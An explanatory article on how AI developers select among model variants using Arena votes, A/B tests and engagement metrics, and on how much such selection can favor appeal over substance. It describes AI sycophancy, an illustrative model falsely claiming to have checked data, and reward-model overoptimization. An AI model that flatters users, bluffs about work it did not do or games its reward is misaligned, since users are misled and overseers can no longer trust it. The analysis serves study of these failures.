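# Selection among AI model versions by leaderboards, A/B tests and user feedback

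## How developers choose which version of a model people get

A large language model is a program that writes text, and what it writes depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta usually make several versions, or variants, of a model before a release. The variants may differ in training data, training recipe, settings, or system prompt, which is a standing instruction that the developer places before every conversation. Selection means choosing among finished variants by some score, without changing their weights.

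Much of that score comes from people's reactions. Visitors to a public ranking site vote between anonymous answers. Chatbot users press a thumbs-up button or come back the next day. When a company withdraws a version that people like, some of them ask for it back. These reactions help determine which variants survive. How strong is this selection compared with ordinary training, and does it favor answers that serve people better or answers that make a better impression?

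### From training to release

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update reaches ChatGPT. OpenAI published it shortly after withdrawing an April 2025 version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users. An update begins as a collection of small changes, such as fresher data or a new way of scoring answers during training. Engineers test many of these changes separately and then combine them into one candidate model. Some selection probably happens during this testing, since a change that tests badly is unlikely to be included, though the engineers are still comparing individual changes rather than whole models.

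The candidate next goes through offline evaluations, which test it on fixed sets of questions in mathematics, coding and chat. OpenAI treats the results as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for usefulness. Staff who know the company's guidelines for model behavior also talk with the candidate at length, in what they call "vibe checks". Safety evaluations can block a launch, but in spring 2025 the ones that could do so mostly tested for direct harms by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination (confident invention) more to track progress than to block launches.

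A candidate that gets this far goes into a small A/B test, in which the company gives randomly chosen groups of live users different variants and compares how they react. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts, which of two answers people prefer side by side, and patterns of use. People at the company then weigh these numbers against the testers' impressions and either release the candidate to everyone or keep the current model. The company can reverse the decision for a while. In April 2025, OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the previous version.

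*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In each round, the team scores several checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at different points in training) and picks the best for deployment. The chosen checkpoint must also pass automated safety checks and a red-team review, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior. The A/B test typically sends 10 percent of traffic to the new model and 10 percent to the current one for a week. The team judges success by engagement breadth (roughly how regularly users show up during the week) and engagement depth (how much those who show up use the product). Neither metric measures whether a conversation helped the user. Seven of the eight versions that followed the public launch raised both metrics, breadth by up to 8.8 percent and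 depth by up to 19.4 percent.

Developers often reach the last stage with several candidates left. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit by researchers at the AI company Cohere and several universities, calls this a very common scenario. The finalists tend to perform about equally well overall while each does better on different tasks, and a clear lead on a leaderboard can tip the decision. People's reactions probably matter most when other tests cannot separate the candidates.

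### Where people's reactions come in

The most public way for developers to choose between versions is to test them on Arena, a voting site first called Chatbot Arena and later LMArena. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on April 30, 2026, a developer may enter one or more variants of an unreleased model under anonymous labels. The site collects at least 1,000 votes on each variant, unless the developer withdraws it first, then reports the results privately and takes the variant down. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private Meta variants on the site shortly before Meta released Llama 4. Arena tells voters in its *FAQ* that their voice can "directly influence which models move forward".

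Tests inside a live product reach people who are there to get something done and may not know that the company is comparing models. From November 1 to 14, 2025, xAI sent preliminary builds of a new version of its chatbot Grok to a growing share of its traffic, without an announcement, and ran blind comparisons between the old and new models. The new model won 64.78 percent of them, according to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025). The company also entered the new model on the Arena leaderboard under code names.

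Version retention means keeping an old model in service because users want it, when the company would normally retire it. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes a small case of such demand. Google had fine-tuned its Gemini model for its own engineers, and an A/B test among 29,000 users blindly assigned some of them to ordinary Gemini. Those users complained that quality had dropped, and some looked for ways around the experiment to get the customized model back. Their preference seems well founded, because the customized model also did better on more objective measures, including how much of its code survived. User demand can therefore reflect real quality, at least among professionals who see whether the code works.

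### How votes become an Arena score

On Arena a visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site reveals the names only after the vote. Simply counting wins would favor a model that happened to meet weak opponents, so Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking players on the basis of pairwise contests. Each model gets one number, its Arena score, and the gap between two scores fixes how often one model should beat the other:

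P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

A computer then searches for the scores that would have made the votes cast most probable. LMSYS, the research group that founded the site, explained in *Chatbot Arena* (2023) why it had switched to this method. It had begun with the Elo system from chess, which counts recent games more heavily because players improve or decline. A model with fixed weights does not change, so the order of the votes should not matter. LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss.

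On the text leaderboard of November 22, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth with 1,502 (Arena, 2026). The 25-point gap gives 10^(−25/400), or about 0.87, so Gemini 4 Carbon should win 1/1.87, or about 54 percent, of the votes between the two. A model needs a much larger lead to win by a wide margin. *The Token Games* (2026), a benchmark of puzzle duels between models, notes that on the same scale a 100-point lead corresponds to about 64 percent and a 400-point lead to about 91 percent. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points, one more than Fable 5.2, so voters had almost no preference between the two in everyday chat.

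Arena requires at least one public model in every battle, so developers cannot test unreleased variants directly against each other there. They have to compare the variants' results against public models. This relies on the method's assumption that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A will tend to beat C. Chance can also affect the comparison, because after 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score still has a standard error of about 11 points, nearly half the gap between first and eighth place in November.

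Arena can correct for some habits of its voters. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it found that people in one new type of battle favored the answer on the left, and it added a term to its statistical model to correct for this. In June it opened a separate leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. That leaderboard uses behavior such as file downloads and retries as well as votes. Voters still choose the answer they prefer, and they don't have to check whether it is right.

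### Selection and gradient training

Gradient training changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model writes answers to a prompt, a reward signal scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats many times. Selection among five finished variants happens once and can only return one of the five. Voting therefore cannot produce honest advice if none of the variants gives it, or make flattery worse if all five flatter to the same degree.

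Developers rely on selection partly because they cannot use gradients to train a model directly on the outcomes they care about. Nie and colleagues describe engagement metrics as non-differentiable, meaning that no derivative connects a small change in one of the model's weights to whether a user returns later. Meta's team therefore built reward models, separate models that predict which answer a human annotator would prefer or whether a user will continue the conversation. It trained the chat model mainly on the predicted preferences and used real engagement data afterwards, in the A/B test.

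On user traffic, version 12's answers beat the previous version's in 70.7 percent of the reward model's comparisons, well above the usual 50 to 65 percent. But in the live test, breadth rose only 0.05 percent and depth fell by 2.9 percent. The chat model had become good at getting high scores from the reward model, and the team could see this only from the live test and a poor score on Meta's internal traffic. The team has since treated a reward-model win rate above 65 percent as a warning.

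An A/B test is a weaker safeguard when the model has already been trained on the same kind of feedback that the test measures. OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in an update that it later withdrew, and these ratings were also among the metrics in its A/B tests. If users tend to give a thumbs-up to agreeable but bad advice, training rewards the model for that advice and the A/B test then counts it in the update's favor.

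Some techniques combine selection with gradient training. Meta's team had models write several answers to a real user's message, kept the answer that the reward model scored highest, and trained the next version on it. This method, called rejection sampling, belongs with gradient training because it selects among answers rather than model versions, and then updates the weights.

### How one round feeds the next

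Selection becomes continual when the winner of one round shapes the candidates of the next. The developer may keep training the winner's weights or reuse the winner's training method. Meta's team compared two reinforcement learning algorithms in an A/B test, found that one gave 1.52 percent more breadth, and used it from then on.

A new version can also inherit from its predecessor through training data. Nie and colleagues describe training that starts from Llama 3.1, a general model that Meta had already released, so a new version need not take any weights from its predecessor, but it does learn from people's conversations with that predecessor. Training on prompts from the latest model's traffic gave 10.6 percent more depth than training on prompts from earlier versions. Even a losing variant may contribute to later models, because Arena gives developers conversation data from its tests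 of unreleased models to help them improve their models.

A loop like this can correct its own excesses. Emoji use jumped in Meta's versions 11 and 12. After version 12 performed poorly, the team changed its instructions to annotators and its mix of data, which reduced emoji use. The team had two warnings, the emoji count and the fall in engagement. But version 11 had raised engagement depth by 18.2 percent even though emoji use was already rising. Engagement figures don't reveal a fault that users enjoy, so developers have to think to measure it separately.

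### Substance, sycophancy and impression management

Suppose someone planning to open a café asks a chatbot to review the monthly budget. It lists 9,000 euros in sales, 2,500 in rent and 3,000 in supplies, for a profit of 3,500, but omits 5,000 in wages. One version of the model replies that the plan is thorough and the café is bound to do well. Another says it has checked the figures against current industry data, though it has looked nothing up. A third points out that wages are missing and calculates that the café would lose 1,500 euros a month.

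The reply about the wages has substance, meaning the correctness, usefulness and honest advice that a fully informed user would value. Calling the plan thorough is sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The invented check is impression management, which is behavior that makes a model look better to its judges than it is. One reply can easily contain both faults, but they are distinct, since a model can also bluff about its research while delivering bad news. Friendliness is neither fault, and the reply about the wages could open with a kind word without losing substance.

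Someone planning to open a business rates the model's answer within a minute or so, months before the wage bill arrives. Immediate ratings can therefore favor answers that praise the plan or bluff, even if no one at the model's developer wants that.

Selection can favor flattery even if the model doesn't want anything. The flattering variant may flatter only because its training data happened to include more cheerful customer-service talk. If users rate it higher and the company releases it for that reason, flattery becomes more common among the models in use. Similarly, the term "impression management" covers bluffs that are an accidental result of training as well as those a model produces in pursuit of a goal.

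## Calculating how much selection these choices apply

If users prefer flattering variants, flattery can become more common among the models that developers release. How much more common depends partly on how many variants the developers compare, and arithmetic gives an upper limit on the effect of that number.

### Bits of selection

If a developer has eight finished variants and will release one, it can narrow them to four, then two, then one. Each halving is one bit of selection, so this choice applies three bits. Choosing one of N variants applies log2 N bits, the number of times N can be halved before reaching one. Choosing among five finalists can therefore apply up to about 2.3 bits, and choosing among the 27 private variants that Singh and colleagues counted on Arena can apply up to about 4.8.

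These figures are maximums. If everyone at the company already knows which variant will win, the test applies no selection. A test of one candidate against the current model applies a full bit only if both are equally likely to win. If candidates pass such tests nine times out of ten, each test applies about 0.47 bits on average.

Collecting more votes doesn't raise the limit. If 27 variants receive 1,000 votes each, the developer collects 27,000 votes but uses them to make one choice out of 27. Extra votes only make the best variant more likely to win.

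### KL divergence

The best of five variants doesn't always come from the best fifth of everything the developer could have made, because all five may be mediocre. If the developer's methods produce variants at random, the chance that at least one of the five comes from the best fifth is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent. Counting halvings overstates the selection because it treats this chance as 100 percent.

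The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far selection shifts the odds of getting each variant. For each variant, the calculation divides its chance of winning the selection by its chance of turning up in a single random draw, then takes the logarithm of that ratio. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, weighted by each variant's chance of winning. It is zero if selection leaves the odds unchanged. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses it to measure the amount of optimization applied.

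For best-of-N the calculation is short. Place every variant that the developer could have made on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a variant at 0.8 scores better than 80 percent of the others. A random variant is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale. All N variants land below a point u with probability u^N. It follows that the winner is N × u^(N−1) times as likely to land near u as a single random variant is. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio. For the winner, ln u averages −1/N, so

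KL = ln N + (N − 1) × (−1/N) = ln N − (N − 1)/N

The result is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

| Variants (N) | log2 N, in bits | KL divergence, in nats | KL divergence, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 27 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 50 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 4.2 |

Increasing the number of variants from 27 to 50 adds less than one bit by either measure. A developer who wants much stronger selection has to multiply the number of variants, and each one costs money to train and test.

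The KL formula gives an upper limit, though researchers often treated it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, and showed that the formula comes close to the true value when draws rarely repeat. In their counterexample, one of two equally likely outcomes always beats the other, so the KL divergence never exceeds one bit, however many draws one makes. Selection among finalists could have a similar limit. If half of a developer's variants flatter and voters always prefer flattery, then five variants include a flattering one 97 percent of the time, and testing 50 barely raises that chance.

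Beirami and colleagues also calculate that the best of N draws beats a fresh random draw at most N/(N + 1) of the time, which is 83 percent for five draws and 96 percent for 27. They studied programs that generate several answers and keep the best, whereas a developer chooses among whole models. Their formulas apply to models too if the variants are independent draws. But variants from one company usually share most of their training, which makes them more alike than independent draws, so the real figures are probably lower.

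### A limit for any single property

Suppose each variant has a probability p of having some property, such as a tendency to praise bad business plans. The winner can have the property only if at least one of the N variants has it. The probability that at least one has it can't be larger than the individual probabilities added together, which is N × p. Therefore

P(winner has the property) ≤ N × p

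The proof works for any score, even if voters reward the property as strongly as possible, and it doesn't require the variants to be independent. If one variant in a hundred praises bad plans, choosing among 27 can raise the chance of selecting such a variant to at most 27 percent. If the variants are independent and voters always pick one that praises bad plans when it is available, the chance is 24 percent.

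This bound also explains how the two measures in the table are related. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives limits on a family of measures called Rényi divergences. KL is one member of the family, and others put more weight on the outcomes whose probability rose most. For the member that counts only the largest increase, the limit is log N. So log2 N is the logarithm of the largest factor by which best-of-N can raise the probability of any one property, while KL averages the logarithm of the change over all outputs.

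### How much of the winner's lead is luck

A variant can get the best score without being the best, because it happened to get generous voters or easy questions. This section has ignored that possibility so far. When it happens, the variant's measured score exceeds its true quality, which is called the winner's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens even when each separate estimate is unbiased, because choosing the highest estimate favors those that are too high.

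The 2007 correction to their paper gives the size of the effect for three options. If all three are equally good, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the measurement error. If each option is one standard deviation better than the next, the average shortfall is 0.54, and the chooser picks the best option 73 percent of the time. With gaps of three standard deviations, the shortfall is close to zero.

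For a larger field, suppose that the variants' true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, and that measurement adds an independent, bell-shaped error with standard deviation e. Measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²), and the winner's expected lead over the average variant is

lead = i × √(s² + e²)

Here i is the selection intensity, the number of standard deviations by which the best of N draws is expected to exceed the average. It is 1.16 for five variants, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. Each value is half the expected distance between the highest and lowest of N draws, calculated from the formulas in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026).

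A variant with a high score has usually had both good quality and good luck, and each contributes to the lead in proportion to its variance. The real share is s²/(s² + e²), which splits the lead into two parts:

real part = i × s² / √(s² + e²)

winner's-curse part = i × e² / √(s² + e²)

Animal breeders have long used the same reasoning. A farmer who breeds from the heaviest animals gets heavier offspring, but the gain is only a share of the parents' lead because part of that lead came from good feeding or chance. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies this "breeder's equation" to programs that repeatedly revise themselves. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues at Meta, 2026) uses a similar share to discount the results of A/B tests that led to a launch.

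This example assumes 27 variants whose true Arena scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and a measurement error of 10 points, which corresponds to about 1,200 votes per variant. Measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(225 + 100), or about 18 points, and the winner should lead the average by about 36. True differences account for 225/325, or 69 percent, of the variance in measured scores, so about 25 points of the lead are real and 11 are luck. The other rows of this table change one assumption at a time.

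| True spread | Error | Winner's lead | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 10 points (about 1,200 votes each) | 36 | 25 | 11 |
| 15 points | 3.5 points (about 10,000 votes each) | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| 5 points | 10 points (about 1,200 votes each) | 22 | 4 | 18 |

The last row probably resembles many final decisions, since finalists tend to perform about equally well overall. The winner still appears to lead by 22 points, but most of that lead is luck. Noise weakens selection for good and bad traits alike, so if the vote is nearly random, it does little to favor either the most useful variant or the most flattering one.

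In these formulas, "true quality" means the score that a variant would get from an unlimited number of votes. If voters like flattery, a flattering variant can have higher true quality than its rivals even if its answers have no more substance.

### How well the formula works

Hu and Tang tested the split on language models that rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by topic. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of its instructions. They picked the version that scored best on a small set of questions, then measured how much of its lead remained on other questions. They did this in nine settings, with selection sets of 8 to 256 questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the formula's estimate of the real share of the lead differed from the observed share by 0.064 on average.

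With 16 questions, the real share ranged from 1 percent to 51 percent. The formula overestimated this share when effects had heavy tails, which in these runs came from a few disastrous rewrites. Such rewrites increase the overall spread, which makes the test look more reliable, but they don't make the good rewrites easier to rank.

Mudd and colleagues address a different failure of the bell-curve assumption. If an A/B test shows an unusually large effect, the change may really be that good, in which case a fixed discount would lower the estimate too much. Their method therefore discounts extreme results less than ordinary ones.

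The winner's curse also appears on benchmarks that don't rely on votes. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly redrew the test questions of 14 benchmarks and ranked the models again to estimate how much sampling luck raises the top scores. The estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 software engineering tasks, two systems tied for first place with 79.2 percent. Xu and colleagues estimated that their true level was about 0.9 points lower. The record rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

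The correction was tested by ranking the models on half of the questions and scoring them again on the other half. The top model's score was off by 2.38 points on average before the correction and 0.73 after it. Larger tests also reduce the part of the top score that comes from luck, but it shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many.

### Votes needed to tell two variants apart

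Suppose one variant is truly 10 Arena points better than another. The Bradley-Terry formula gives it 1/(1 + 10^(−10/400)), or about 51.44 percent, of the votes between them, so a test has to detect a difference of about 1.44 percentage points from an even split.

Each vote is close to a coin toss, so after n votes the winning share has a standard error of 0.5/√n. Researchers commonly ask for 5 percent significance, meaning that two equal variants produce a false alarm only 5 percent of the time, and 80 percent power, meaning that the test detects a real difference 80 percent of the time. To meet both standards, the true difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. This gives

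n = (2.80 × 0.5 / 0.0144)² ≈ 9,500 votes

The number of votes needed to tell two variants apart falls quickly as the gap between them grows, to about 2,400 at 20 points and fewer than 400 at 50 points.

These figures assume that voters compare the two variants directly and never declare a tie. Unreleased variants can't be paired with each other on Arena, so the developer has to compare two scores, each with its own error. Detecting a 10-point gap with the same certainty then takes about 19,000 votes per variant against evenly matched opponents, or 38,000 in all. At Arena's usual minimum of 1,000 votes each, the better of two variants 10 points apart gets the higher score about 74 percent of the time.

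A developer who has to release something can reasonably choose the leading variant anyway. If that choice is wrong, the released variant is only slightly worse by the voters' standard. It could be worse by a larger margin on qualities that the vote doesn't measure.

### Adding up several rounds

Bits of selection from successive rounds add up. Suppose a developer releases five updates and chooses each from five finalists. There are 5^5, or 3,125, possible sequences of choices, so together the choices apply at most 11.6 bits. Measured by KL divergence, the total is at most about 5.8 bits. By the same reasoning as for a single round, five rounds can make any property of the last model at most 3,125 times as likely as without selection.

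The final model reflects this total only if each winner's traits carry over into the next set of finalists. If the developer builds every set from scratch and ignores the earlier results, the fifth release reflects only the fifth choice, which applies at most 2.3 bits. The new finalists must also differ from each other in the trait that the score rewards, because voters have almost nothing to choose between if all five are near-copies of the last winner.

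When both conditions hold, repeated selection can gain more than a single large test. If the true spread is again 15 points and the error is 10, and each round's finalists scatter around the previous winner, a choice among five gains about 14.5 real points per round, or about 73 over five rounds. Testing the same 25 variants at once would gain only about 25 points, and testing 3,125 at once, which allows the same 11.6 bits of selection as the five rounds, would gain only about 44. Later rounds start where earlier ones ended, so they can reach variants that would have been extremely rare at the start.

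Model versions rarely inherit traits so completely. New data or a new training recipe can erase a trait that users had selected for. If each update wiped out half of the gains so far, the total gain after the five rounds would be about 28 points instead of 73, and further rounds would add almost nothing. Mutation causes the same problem in biology. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* notes that mutation supplies the useful variants that selection needs but also disrupts existing adaptations.

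Hu and Tang's experiments show how quickly useful variation can run out. They let one of the newer models revise a one-sentence instruction over 20 rounds. The first round produced 90 to 112 percent of the final gain. In later rounds, only 7 percent of the rewrites on one task and 20 percent on another improved on the version they would replace. AI developers add new data and methods between updates, so they should run out of improvements more slowly.

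Luck can also build up over the rounds. Hu and Tang's loops reused the same questions in every round. Final scores were higher than accuracy on unseen questions by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. On one task, sorting bank customers' requests, loops with 16 questions raised their score on those questions by 12.5 points, while their accuracy on unseen questions fell by 0.6 points.

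A live A/B test collects new user reactions each time, which avoids the problem of reused questions, but it can still favor a worse model. Suppose a candidate is 10 points worse than the current model and the comparison has a standard error of 10 points. The candidate will come out ahead about 16 percent of the time, and in those cases it will look about 5 points better on average. Hu and Tang show that if all candidates are slightly worse than the current model, a rule that accepts any apparent improvement makes quality decline over time.

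### Comparison with gradient training

One can count the bits in reinforcement learning in a similar way. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), published by the AI company Thinking Machines, John Schulman and colleagues estimated that policy-gradient methods, a common kind of reinforcement learning for language models, learn on the order of one bit per episode. An episode is one attempt at a task, followed by a reward.

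After each attempt, the algorithm calculates the direction in which to change the weights to make the same answer more likely. This direction depends on what the model wrote and on its current weights. The algorithm then multiplies it by the advantage, a single number that reflects how much better or worse the reward was than usual. Only the advantage contains new information about what the reward favors. If it can take B values, it carries at most log2 B bits, so a verdict of right or wrong gives at most one bit and a rating with 16 levels gives at most four.

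The totals are far larger than for selection among variants because training involves so many episodes. In one experiment, Schulman and colleagues used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, or about 320,000 bits. They counted 5.3 million episodes, and so about 5.3 million bits, in the training of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The five rounds of selection in the example above apply at most 11.6 bits, about as many as a dozen episodes.

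Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text, provides much more information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that it provides about 3 bits per token (a word or part of a word). A model trained on 10 trillion tokens, roughly the paper's figure for GPT-4, would therefore receive about 30 trillion bits.

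These counts are upper limits. An episode gives a full bit only if the model succeeds about half the time. At a 99 percent success rate it gives about 0.08 bits, and a model that always fails learns nothing from its rewards. Schulman and colleagues add that the one-bit estimate may apply only to policy-gradient methods, since other kinds of reinforcement learning could get more information from each episode.

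OpenAI's older comparison in *Measuring Goodhart's law* supports the same conclusion. On tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could move a model's answers about 10 nats of KL divergence from where they started before real quality began to fall. Moving them that far by generating many answers and keeping the best (best-of-n) would take about 60,000 answers per request. For small shifts, though, OpenAI found that best-of-n gained more quality per nat than reinforcement learning.

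### Why a few bits can matter

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an explicitly speculative essay, tries to explain why reinforcement learning works so well when it takes in so little information. It accepts the bit counts but argues that some bits are more valuable than others. A reward for success carries information only about the task, while most of what a model learns in pretraining has little to do with any particular task. The essay suggests that a few relevant bits are enough when the model is already close to the desired behavior, but that they can't teach it something like a language from scratch.

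In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze all of a model's roughly 7 billion weights and used reinforcement learning to adjust 13 extra numbers, which take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems rose from 76 to 91 percent. When they trained the same 13 numbers on worked solutions instead, accuracy reached only 83 percent.

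Finding those 13 numbers took many more than 208 bits of feedback. Training went through 7,500 problems three times, and the model made four attempts at each problem on each pass, or about 90,000 attempts in total. The numbers are also useless without the rest of the model, which already contained most of the ability. But the result shows that very little information can greatly change what a large model does.

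Selection among variants can have an even larger effect per bit, because the variants may come from very different training runs. Suppose a developer has trained one variant on millions of thumbs-up ratings and another without them. Choosing between them applies at most one bit of selection, but the chosen variant keeps everything it learned in training. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, it changed how ChatGPT answered users by choosing between two existing models.

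The bit count limits how precisely a developer can select for a trait, and choosing among N models can make any trait at most N times as likely. If each of five independent finalists has a 20 percent chance of being flattering, and voters always prefer flattery, the released model has a 67 percent chance of being flattering. If training produces some unusual form of manipulation in one of every million variants, choosing among five raises its chance to at most five in a million. Gradient training has no such limit, because it can reward small steps toward a behavior until a model that almost never showed it shows it routinely.

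## What theory and simulation predict when the score is imperfect

Voters can reward substance, but they can also reward a warm tone, tidy formatting or praise, so we can't tell which traits will change just from how much selection a developer applies. Appeal here means whatever wins votes without making an answer more useful. If a developer releases the variant with the highest score, how much of the gain is substance and how much is appeal?

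### How far each trait moves

Plant breeders have a similar problem. They rank maize plants by a combined score for yield, height and flowering date, keep the best, and want to know beforehand how much each trait will change. Their rule is

expected shift of a trait = i × Cov(trait, score) / σ

Here i is the selection intensity, which is 1.16 for the best of five, and σ is the standard deviation of the score. Cov is the covariance of the trait and the score. It is calculated by multiplying each candidate's difference from the average trait by its difference from the average score, then averaging the products. It is positive if high scorers tend to have more of the trait.

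The winner's score exceeds the average by i × σ. If traits and scores follow bell curves, each extra point of score comes with Cov/σ² extra units of the trait on average. Multiplying the two gives the rule. In standard deviations of the trait, the shift is i times the correlation between trait and score.

The rule's ingredients appear in two older results from biology, the Price equation and the breeder's equation. In the Price equation, as given in *The Price Equation Program*, selection changes a trait's average by the covariance between the trait and relative fitness. For AI models, relative fitness would be a variant's chance of release divided by the average chance across variants. The breeder's equation multiplies the change by the share that offspring inherit. Hajduk, Walling and colleagues (2020) point out in *The 'algebra of evolution'* that the Price equation also works for a single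 episode of selection within one generation. Releasing one of five finished variants is such an episode, so inheritance matters only if the developer builds on the winner.

Suppose the score is the sum of two independent, normally distributed traits, substance and appeal, each with a standard deviation of 1 among five finalists. The score's standard deviation is then √2, or about 1.41, and each trait's covariance with it is 1. The highest of five scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the top scorer raises substance and appeal by an average of 1.16/1.41, or about 0.82, each, and users who respond to both traits get more of both.

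A trait can become more common among models without having caused anyone to vote for them. Hajduk and colleagues studied 3,808 nestlings of an Australian bird, the superb fairy-wren, over 26 breeding seasons. Heavier nestlings were more likely to survive their first weeks out of the nest, but the researchers found no evidence in the family trees that genes for weight also improved survival. Probably some periods favored both weight and survival. Similarly, a winning variant might use more bullet points only because the training run that improved its advice also changed its formatting. In that case, adding bullet points to the next model would not improve its results.

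Even when the score gives a trait a large weight, the trait moves far only if it varies among the candidates and varies in step with the rest of the score. *Efficiency of a Constrained Linear Genomic Selection Index* (Cerón-Rojas and Crossa, 2019) used a score that added 5 points per tonne of grain per hectare and subtracted 0.3 points per centimeter of plant height and of ear height. In one maize population, it estimated an average yield gain of 0.21 tonnes per hectare per round of selection, while plants became 5.4 centimeters shorter and ears sat 5.8 centimeters lower. Yield accounted for only about a quarter of the improvement in the score.

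### What earlier tests leave for users to choose

Developers usually test finalists on mathematics, coding and other tasks with checkable answers before live users compare them. Suppose those tests have removed the weak candidates, reducing the spread of substance to 0.3, while appeal still has a spread of 1. The covariance of substance with the score falls to 0.3², or 0.09, and the score's standard deviation is √1.09, or about 1.04. Selection then raises substance by only 0.10 and appeal by 1.11.

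Users in this example still care equally about a point of substance and a point of appeal. They just have little substance to choose between. The gap is so wide because the shift depends on the square of the spread, as the same calculation shows for milder screening:

| Spread of substance among finalists | Rise in substance | Rise in appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
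| 0.45 | 0.21 | 1.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 1.11 |

More finalists wouldn't help, since the best of 27 would gain about 0.17 in substance and 1.92 in appeal.

Narrowing the spread in substance to 0.3 means removing 91 percent of its variance. To do that by testing alone, a developer would need a perfect measure of substance and would have to reject more than 99 candidates in 100. *Response to genomic selection*, a paper on breeding, notes that choosing parents usually removes 70 to 90 percent of the variance in the score used to choose them. If a test removes 80 percent of the variance in its own scores, and those scores have a correlation of 0.8 with substance, the remaining spread in substance is about 0.7. Finalists from one company also share most of their training, which narrows the differences in substance further but may narrow those in appeal too. The middle rows of the table are therefore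 probably more realistic than the last. Even in those rows, a late user test selects more for tone than for substance.

This conclusion fails if finalists still differ in substance where it matters to users. Singh and colleagues found that finalists that are about equal overall can each be better at different tasks. The conclusion also fails if users can detect small differences in substance and care about them. If a point of substance moved the score 3.3 times as much as a point of appeal, substance would rise by 0.25 in the last row, and substance and appeal would gain equally, each relative to its own spread. Programmers may be such users, since they can run the code. The Google engineers who complained when an A/B test gave them ordinary Gemini were reacting to a real difference.

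The opposite problem arises if substance and appeal trade off, for example because honest advice disappoints people. When both have a spread of 1, selection can't lower substance unless the trade-off is perfect. When the spread of substance is 0.3, selection lowers substance if the correlation between the two is below −0.3. At a correlation of −0.5, the winner has 0.08 less substance than the average finalist and 1.11 more appeal.

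Early screening can create this trade-off if the testers respond to appeal as well as substance, because a candidate with less appeal then needs more substance to get through. If the two traits are independent among all candidates, keeping the top tenth by their sum produces a correlation of about −0.7 between them among the survivors. If the final vote then gives appeal twice the weight of substance, the winner will tend to have slightly less substance than the average finalist.

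Breeders limit unwanted shifts by adding constraints to selection. When Cerón-Rojas and Crossa required yield to rise by half a tonne for every centimeter of height the plants lost, the estimated gain in yield tripled to 0.67 tonnes, while the gain in the total score fell only from 4.52 to 4.24. AI developers could similarly limit how much appeal rises relative to substance, but they would need a separate measure of each.

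### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that optimizing a proxy can fail to serve the goal. Two of them require only selection, so they apply directly to a choice among finished variants. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise. In extremal Goodhart, high scores occur under unfamiliar conditions, where the usual relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds.

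Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a feature that accompanies quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers may be both longer and better, but lengthening an answer without adding information doesn't improve it. Adversarial Goodhart requires a person, or possibly a model, that exploits the measure to pursue its own goals.

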